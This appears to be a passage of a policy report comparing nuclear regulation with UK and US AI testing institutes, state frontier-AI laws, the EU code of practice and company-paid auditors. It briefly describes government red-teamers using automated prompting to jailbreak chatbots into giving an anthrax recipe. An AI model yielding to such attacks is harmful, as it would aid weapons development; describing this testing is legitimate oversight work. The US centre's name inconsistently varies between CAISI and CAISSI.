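The first two safeguards work badly together, because a president with three commissioners from his party and two from the other can dismiss both opponents and still have a quorum. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a larger quorum or a supermajority vote. If the NRC needed four votes to issue a rule or a licence, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party, and dismissing that person would stop the agency from acting. This would also let one or two commissioners block everything, including an urgent safety order, so Congress would need to exempt emergencies. It also wouldn't restrain a president who wanted the NRC to stop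 working.

Colleagues can also restrain a chairman, as they did with Jaczko. The four commissioners who complained about him by letter in 2011 could do so because Obama could not easily dismiss them. A commissioner who wrote such a letter today about a chairman the president favoured would run a much larger risk of dismissal, and only a law or a court ruling could reduce that risk. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has no commission, so its head has no fellow commissioners and no protected term.

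Commissioners had become less secure and more political well before the dismissal. Geiger counts only three who resigned before their terms ended between 1977 and 2010. Of the ten who have left since, he lists seven as resigning early and one as dismissed. Of the 20 people who have joined since 1996, 14 had worked in politics, for example on a congressional staff, compared with roughly a fifth in the early decades. Some of them have been good regulators, but presidents and senators were already choosing people whose views they knew, and a president seldom needs to dismiss commissioners chosen this way.

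## The British and American government institutes that test frontier models

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, get access to new AI models, often before release, and look for ways the models could cause serious harm. They report their findings to their government and the developer, and sometimes to the public. Taxpayers fund both institutes, and neither can stop a company from releasing a model. They have no commissioners, quorum or published dissents, so they lack even the weakened safeguards that the NRC still has. In 2026 UK AISI won more money and moved closer to the prime minister, while CAISI lost two directors and stopped publishing its results.

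*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, describes one of these tests. Four of UK AISI's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute gives such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

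### Is the funding gap six times or eight?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it receives £66 million a year. The American centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written when the centre was still called CAISI, says that AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding.

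Most of the disagreement comes from a loan. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISSI this year, combining the $10 million Congress appropriated with half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal computing projects. The British figure also varies. In 2025 the government allotted the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, as part of a £2 billion AI budget that Highways Magazine says runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. That is £60 million a year if spread evenly. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million into $161 million, there are four possible answers.

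| UK AISI, per year | CAISSI, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £60m ($80.5m) | $10m, without the loan | 8.0 |
| £66m ($88.6m) | $10m, without the loan | 8.9 |
| £60m ($80.5m) | $15m, with the loan | 5.4 |
| £66m ($88.6m) | $15m, with the loan | 5.9 |

So both published figures are defensible. Six times is a fair comparison of what each body could spend in 2026, but eight or nine times is a better guide to how many people each can afford to keep, because the loan covers only two years.

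The gap is also growing. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute without saying how many years it would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If it covers three, UK AISI will have about £106 million a year, 14 times CAISI's appropriation. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that the British institute had £100 million to last until 2030 and the American one had $10 million for the year, a figure that hasn't changed since.

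Headcounts are less exact. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. Transformer reports that this is more than three times CAISI's staff, which would give CAISI a few dozen people, up from about a dozen in 2024. Some of CAISI's staff are very good, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

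A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million for CAISSI. Its supporters wanted more, but a procedural rule limited them to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. A draft of a much broader bill would authorise $100 million. Neither bill would guarantee the funding, because Congress would still have to appropriate it.

### Access by agreement

No statute sets out the duties of either body. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science department, which had housed UK AISI, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He needed no vote in Parliament, and a later prime minister could move or close the institute just as easily. CAISSI sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, nobody in the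 federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to it. The House bill would at least write CAISSI's existing functions into law.

British ministers have declined to give UK AISI legal powers. When an MP asked about this in July 2025, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. When asked about compulsory safety assessments in April 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute's job is to build up evidence and inform ministers' decisions.

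Developers therefore choose whether to give the institutes access to their models. CAISSI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). UK AISI has its own arrangements with developers, including a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities.

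A developer can refuse access, or grant it too late for a thorough test, and the institute cannot penalize it. A reactor owner can't do that to the NRC, whose resident inspectors have an office on the site. But developers also need the institutes for some tests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the body's founding paper, says that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon needs advice from people who are allowed to know how such weapons work. Both sides would lose something if the arrangement ended, but the developer could still sell its product.

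UK AISI also depends on the American government for access to models. The chair of a House of Commons committee said in 2026 that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models. Such delays can happen even when the institute has an excellent relationship with the American company that developed the model.

A company may be franker with a tester that can't punish it, which is a reason to leave the institutes without powers. Narayan has said that the institute's close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing". But a developer can ignore what such a tester tells it. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The institute works mainly on weapons and hacking, so this is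 weak evidence about the quality of its tests, but it does show how much harm a voluntary scheme can miss. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

### What the public gets to see

UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It has also posted a study on its website that estimates how far two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trail the best closed models at hacking.

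The UK's AI Security Institute has been more guarded about the companies that give it access. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that it had published detailed tests of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had tested 22 others without naming them. Across 1.8 million attempts, it identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and found a way past the safeguards of every model. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could not use these results to find out which one fails more easily.

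Institutes have a good reason to keep models anonymous in their findings, since naming the weakest one would show attackers which to target. But anonymity also spares the developer embarrassment, and an institute that needs that developer's next model has a motive to be tactful. Outsiders cannot tell which reason led an institute to withhold a name. Any term in an institute's agreement with a developer that lets the developer delay or veto a finding would therefore matter more than most budget questions.

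CAISI's silence is easier to interpret. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. By August members of Congress were asking why.

Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. This is weak evidence about CAISSI's competence, because the developers write those documents and some of CAISSI's work may be classified. But the public now has to rely mainly on the British institute to learn what governments have found in American models.

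### Salaries, and what a hiring ban would cost

Most job offers at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its advertisement for technical staff, *Expression of Interest*. Each salary combines ordinary civil service pay with a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half the total. The government also contributes 28.97 per cent to a pension, calculated on the base salary alone.

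UK AISI's top advertised salary is worth about $195,000. That is close to the limit of just under $200,000 on the ordinary US federal pay scales, although special authorities let agencies pay some people more. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would track the most dangerous abilities of its models, at $555,000 plus shares. Even excluding the shares, that is nearly three times UK AISI's top advertised salary. One senior post in San Francisco isn't a fair measure of what every researcher would earn, especially in London, but a gap would remain even after a good deal of adjustment for seniority and location.

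People still join the institute because it offers early access to several companies' models and freedom from product pressure, a combination no single developer can match. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models, went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

Many of UK AISI's senior staff worked for AI developers before joining. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became the institute's chief technology officer. In September 2026 she became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

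A ban on hiring former developer staff would have excluded all three of them, as well as Christiano at CAISSI. It would also shrink the pool of future recruits. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. Most of those jobs aren't at frontier developers, so a ban would exclude a smaller share of candidates. But it would exclude the people who have trained and tested the largest models, and few universities have enough computing power to provide that experience.

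An institute that kept hiring them could try to match their pay, if its budget allowed. If each body wanted 30 senior specialists and had to offer each an extra £200,000 a year, it would need another £6 million a year, or about $8 million. That is a tenth of UK AISI's present budget and four-fifths of CAISI's appropriation.

Recusal is a much smaller burden. A tester who came from one of the five developers under agreement could avoid that company's cases for the usual year and still work on the other four. This is harder in a team of a few dozen, where one recusal may remove the only person who understands a particular risk.

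A long ban on returning to industry would deter recruits, as it would at the NRC, and the studies of SEC lawyers and patent examiners suggest that the danger of letting staff return depends on what the next employer wants. Developers hire people who are good at breaking models, which gives someone on Davies's team a reason to be tough. A manager who negotiates access has less reason to be tough, because a developer might value that person mainly for being agreeable.

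### Shares, second jobs and company money

The best-documented ethics rules at UK AISI are those for Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became its first chair in June 2023, when it was still a taskforce. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists what he agreed with the science department's top civil servant. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two smaller AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera, at their June 2023 price, so that he would not profit from any rise in their value after his appointment. He arranged not to profit personally from his stake in Stability AI. He also promised to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to pass on confidential information.

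The fixed sale price was a strict condition, given how steeply Anthropic's value later rose. Other conditions were looser. Hogarth kept his job at Plural, an investment firm, and recused himself only from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He and the department set these terms in a private agreement, which the department then published, whereas the NRC has a standing list of forbidden shares.

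Less senior staff have to follow the Civil Service Code, and Britain's business appointment rules can require officials to get clearance, or accept limits on lobbying, before they take an outside job. These rules deal with one move at a time, so they work less well for someone with several positions in the same field. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, questioned Matt Clifford's new global lobbying role at Anthropic in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford had been the prime minister's AI adviser, and he intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. That is a fair question, because much of the research ARIA funds is on AI, and a chair who recused himself from all of it would miss much of the agency's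 work.

Clifford was not on the institute's staff, but its founder and the first director of its American equivalent have made similar moves. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. Elizabeth Kelly, the American director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Her institute had signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Unlike Merrifield, she could not grant or refuse anything a company legally needed, and there is no evidence that the later job affected the agreement with Anthropic.

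Company money reaches British AI safety research in smaller and less obvious ways. UK AISI pays for its tests from public funds, but Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the backers of the £15 million fund it launched in 2025 for outside research on alignment. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost a developer much less than their list price, and using them makes the lab's scientists familiar with the developer's products. If UK AISI ever relied on credits to that extent, a developer could cut the institute's resources directly, without lobbying politicians.

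The institute also has a conflict of interest inside the government. The Cabinet Office now runs the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector, so the department that wants the civil service to use these models also employs the people who look for their faults. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over a more severe version of this problem. CAISI has it too, because it sits in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the energy, defence or state departments for that reason.

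### CAISSI and the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISSI's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The post had never had removal protection, so *Trump v. Slaughter* did not affect it. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

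Between those departures, the administration made its most important decisions yet about frontier models without giving CAISI much of a say. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, showing that the government could block a model, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest between people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

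In November ABC News published an Associated Press story that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story relied on two unnamed former officials. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry.

Others think closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode lends this view some support, because CAISSI had the expertise but was in the wrong part of government. UK AISI's experience does too. It advertises its "direct lines to No. 10", Leung advised the prime minister while she was its chief technology officer, and the extra £120 million came three months after the move to the Cabinet Office. But it had won its £240 million a year earlier, while it was still in the science department.

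Closeness has also caused a problem in Britain, though a small one. In September 2026, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a meeting request for almost two months. The institute eventually offered a date when MPs would be away. By the end of November, de Zoete and his fellow director had published a letter to the prime minister.

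CAISI was formally a unit of a standards agency, but that distance from the White House did not protect it from losing Burns or having to stop publishing. UK AISI differs in that it still publishes, so outsiders can compare at least some of its findings with what ministers do. If CAISI published again, an informal reporting line to the White House would be much less worrying. Otherwise, nobody outside government could tell whether the White House had softened a result.

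### Why OpenAI wants its tester to have more money

By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. The British technology trade association techUK had asked for more funding for UK AISI in its budget submission, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120 million "a welcome win".

The NRC's licensees stood to save money from a budget cut in 1998, but AI developers have no such incentive to cut the institutes' budgets, because they pay nothing towards them beyond their ordinary taxes. A bigger CAISI would give OpenAI more free security testing by staff with access to classified information, and a government body to point to when customers ask whether its models are safe. Since the centre can't fine anyone or stop a release, these benefits come with little risk to the company.

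OpenAI's request doesn't show that it wants a weak examiner. A company that hoped to escape scrutiny would probably leave the centre underfunded, and better tests would also help the public. OpenAI may also sincerely want competent testing, including of its rivals. But support for a tester without powers is weak evidence of how a developer would treat one that had them. Lobbying for CAISI to be able to delay OpenAI's own releases would be much stronger evidence.

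### Applying the four questions

The UK AISI gives developers free expert testing, and the public benefits when developers fix the weaknesses it finds. Industry can influence the institute mainly through access and technical information, and then through recruitment. The institute's founding paper set the standard that the country should not be caught off guard by progress in AI. The institute has become stronger by that standard, because it has more money, runs more tests and sees the most dangerous models early.

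Two changes in February 2025 reflect less well on the institute. The British government renamed it, and Kyle (2025), the responsible minister, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day, but the timing was a coincidence, and the minister had every right to set the institute's priorities.

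The other change concerns binding regulation, which Labour's 2024 manifesto promised for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers' answers in 2025 and 2026 fell well short of that promise. Developers gained from the delay and had plenty of contact with the government, but ministers also had their own reasons to hesitate, such as economic growth and relations with Washington. Evidence that developers caused the delay would make this a serious case of capture, though the captured body would be the legislature or the cabinet, because the institute has no authority to regulate.

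It is harder to say who gained in America. Any developer with an embarrassing test result benefits when CAISI stops publishing. But Anthropic's former employee was dismissed and its models were blocked, while OpenAI wanted the centre to have more support. An industry this divided doesn't fit the usual picture of capture, although one company could still benefit from a rival's troubles.

The White House exerted its influence through appointments and direct orders. The centre's practice clearly changed from what it had been before June 2026, and the change lasted at least until early November. There is very little evidence on the fourth question. Transformer says business leaders were among those who influenced the decision on Mythos, but that decision concerned export controls, not the centre's reports. Hatheway argues that CAISSI was never independent of industry influence, because it works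 through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact". Those facts show that the centre depends on industry, which would make it easier to capture. The dismissal of Burns and the end of publication look like political control.

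## Company-written safety frameworks and company-paid auditors in state and EU law

Frontier developers can refuse to let the British and American institutes test their models, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have put legal duties on them. In the three states, most of what a developer must obey is its own safety framework, a document it writes to state which risks it tests for and what it will do about them.

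### California: a promise the company writes itself

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year.

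The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a "catastrophic risk", the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside testers and the protection of unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

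The legislature specified the subjects a framework must cover but let companies decide how to address them. A developer could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model is likely to reach it for years and still comply, as long as it publishes the threshold, explains how it tests for it and runs the tests. The state's Attorney General can sue over a missing document, a materially false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework, but not over a threshold that is too high. The developer can also loosen its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

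Vague promises are therefore safer for companies than precise ones. A company that promises to cancel a release after a bad test result risks a penalty if it releases the model anyway, but a promise to weigh the result carefully is hard to break. Even the maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large and 0.005 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion.

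There are good arguments for this design, since nobody knows the right thresholds yet and a number written into a statute would soon be out of date. The legislature found that the main developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was uneven. A legal duty makes the frameworks easier to compare and stops a company from quietly ignoring its own. Staff who work on safety risks can also report a breach to the Attorney General, and the law forbids retaliation against them. That may matter more than the published documents, because an outsider can rarely tell whether a company followed its own procedure. The reports on incidents, internal risks and employees' complaints are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see little of them.

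NRC staff could reject parts of NEI's reactor guidance before any plant relied on it, but no official in California has to accept a framework before it takes effect. The state's emergency office receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments but has no power over a framework's content. Developers pay no fee under the law, so the state has to fund enforcement from its ordinary budget.

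### New York's office and its levy

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of it follows California's law closely, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. A developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The developer's safety framework must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects.

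The more important difference is that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements. The office could probably define how much detail is enough, but it probably could not set the thresholds itself, because the law leaves that to the developer. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

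The department divides the office's costs among large developers in proportional shares, and no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. The law doesn't define what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight companies split it equally, each would pay $500,000. If two of them left New York, the other six would pay about $667,000 each. The NRC's annual fee works similarly, but reactor owners pay millions of dollars per reactor, while this bill would be trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Developers therefore have much more reason to lobby over what the office may do with its rule-making power than over the size of the levy.

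The version of the act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An official could have used that ban against a company with a weak framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the final text has neither the ban nor the higher penalties.

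Developers clearly gained compared with the June version. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, and a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. But Hochul also had reasons to match California, since the Trump administration was threatening states that wrote their own AI rules, and the new office and its levy went beyond California's law. Similarly, in California in 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits, after OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Industry pressure is publicly documented in both states, but the public record doesn't establish that it was decisive. If this was capture, it was capture of a governor's office, since no regulator existed yet.

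### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that don't depend on what a company has promised. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A developer could follow its own weak safety framework exactly and still breach the duty to mitigate risks.

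The details are in a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the act, while a company that doesn't must convince the Commission some other way. Nuclear plants use NEI's guides in a similar way, but NEI writes those guides itself. For the code, the AI Office picked 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to lead four working groups and write the text.

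- Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, led the work on transparency and copyright.
- Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, led the work on identifying and assessing risks.
- Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, led the work on technical safeguards.
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the work on companies' internal governance.

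Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the code from September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version in July 2025, more than two months after the act's deadline.

The most disputed change between drafts concerned the risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model must assess. The December draft listed five: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. In the March draft the chairs moved discrimination to a second list of risks to consider. The final code kept the other four and requires developers to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights. By then Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, had left the process in protest, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated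 the act objected to the change. The chairs had a legal argument for it, because the act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate.

Developers also got looser terms on outside testing than many critics wanted. The final code requires independent evaluators, but exempts a developer if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

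Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that the big developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings. The groups also objected that Wavestone, a consultancy the Commission had hired for the project, was a business partner of Microsoft.

Some companies objected as well. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to delay parts of the act for two years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

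Complaints from both sides don't prove that the code is balanced, since one side may have better grounds. The developers had more access, and the change on discrimination suited them. But the chairs were independent, and no published evidence shows that the companies' workshops caused the change. The code is much tougher than the American laws in one respect, because signatories must give the AI Office their framework and a risk report on each model, so an official with power to act sees them.

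### What the AI Office can do, and with whom

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, tell the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

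| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, to the code's specifications if it signed |
| Remedy if the framework is weak | None, unless it omits a subject or is misleading | Rules on detail and reporting | An order to reduce the risk, or a fine |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, and a state office for filings and fees | The Commission, through the AI Office |
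| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, if higher |
| Who pays the regulator | Taxpayers | Large developers pay for the office | Taxpayers |

The AI Office has few people for this work. The Commission planned for 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, and in 2025 put the number at more than 125. Those staff also fund research and promote the use of AI, and only one of the five original units dealt specifically with safety. The EU budget funds the office. The Commission charges the largest online platforms a fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act has no such fee.

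Outsiders fill some of the gap. The act provides for a scientific panel, and in 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places. Members, who must be independent of AI developers, can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations. The Commission also put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The firms that know how to test frontier models are likely to want developers as customers too, which would give them a conflict of interest.

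### Who picks and pays the auditor

Illinois has gone further than the other states on outside checks. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses the same template as the California and New York laws but adds a compulsory audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No other American law had required this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

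The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own safety framework, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should get a clean report, and that report would not be evidence that its models are safe.

California, by contrast, regulates AI auditors but does not require companies to use them. AB 1405, one of two bills Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version let the public report misconduct by auditors, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

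The companion law, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending it. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. An auditor may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. The company must not control the auditor, and the auditor must not depend on the company for its operations or management. Working groups will advise the agency on the criteria, and they must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, so developers will help shape the standards for their own auditors.

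No company has to hire one of these organisations, and the main legal benefit of doing so is modest, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. The bill's first version gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers later removed the presumption too, along with a proposed state commission and the fees that would have paid for it.

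The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this model of oversight, as the bill's source. While a fellow at Fathom, Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers should be able to volunteer for oversight by competing private bodies and in return get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He thought a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. His proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, the obvious danger when companies choose between overseers. The legislature kept the private bodies but dropped the protection from lawsuits. This change is poor evidence of capture, since it removed what would have helped developers most.

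In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a compulsory version, in which governments would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy the services of one of them. The paper presents this as a middle way between regulation by officials who lack technical skill and industry standards that voters don't control. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would choose its own regulator. That is a reason to look at how such markets have worked, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

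### What happens when the client pays

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private AI regulation as a game. Private regulators first choose whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to be careful. Good regulators are expensive to run, so in the model they lose one unit per company without a subsidy, while useless ones break even. A flat government payment doesn't make investing in good tests more attractive, because it raises both figures equally.

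Paying regulators only for the violations they find also works badly. If companies know that a regulator is good, they behave, so the regulator finds nothing and earns nothing. It then does better by testing less, and the companies become careless again. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time except when they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught. In the simplest case of their model, a payment of more than one unit is then enough to make good testing worthwhile. One weakness is that the government needs its own experts to discover what the regulators missed. The model also has 50 regulators and 50 companies, while frontier AI has only a handful of each.

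The best real-world evidence on company-paid auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required plants that might pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who reported to the state's pollution board. The state already had rules to protect auditors' independence, such as a limit on how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same plant.

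Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the board over two years and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for the new system, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors whose readings matched theirs earned more. The other 240 plants carried on as before.

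Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants then cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the worst polluters.

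Some auditors who worked under both systems reported honestly on the plants assigned to them while still under-reporting for the clients who had hired them. This fits Makkai and Braithwaite's conclusion, from their work on nursing-home inspectors, that the situation matters more than the person. It also means that a licensing test of auditors' character or competence would not have solved the problem. However, the experiment changed the assignment, payment and checking of auditors together, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone.

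Credit ratings are a closer match for AI in one way, because the product is an expert judgement about risk. Until about 1970, investors paid the agencies that rate bonds. Moody's then began charging the companies that issue them, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were on average higher than Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

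The financial crisis showed how much harm company-paid ratings could do. The official American inquiry found that Moody's had downgraded 73 per cent of the mortgage-backed securities it rated triple-A in 2006 to junk. Bad assumptions about house prices explain part of that failure, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake. But banks could also take a security to another agency if they disliked the likely rating. In 2015 Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department and several states that it had inflated ratings to win business.

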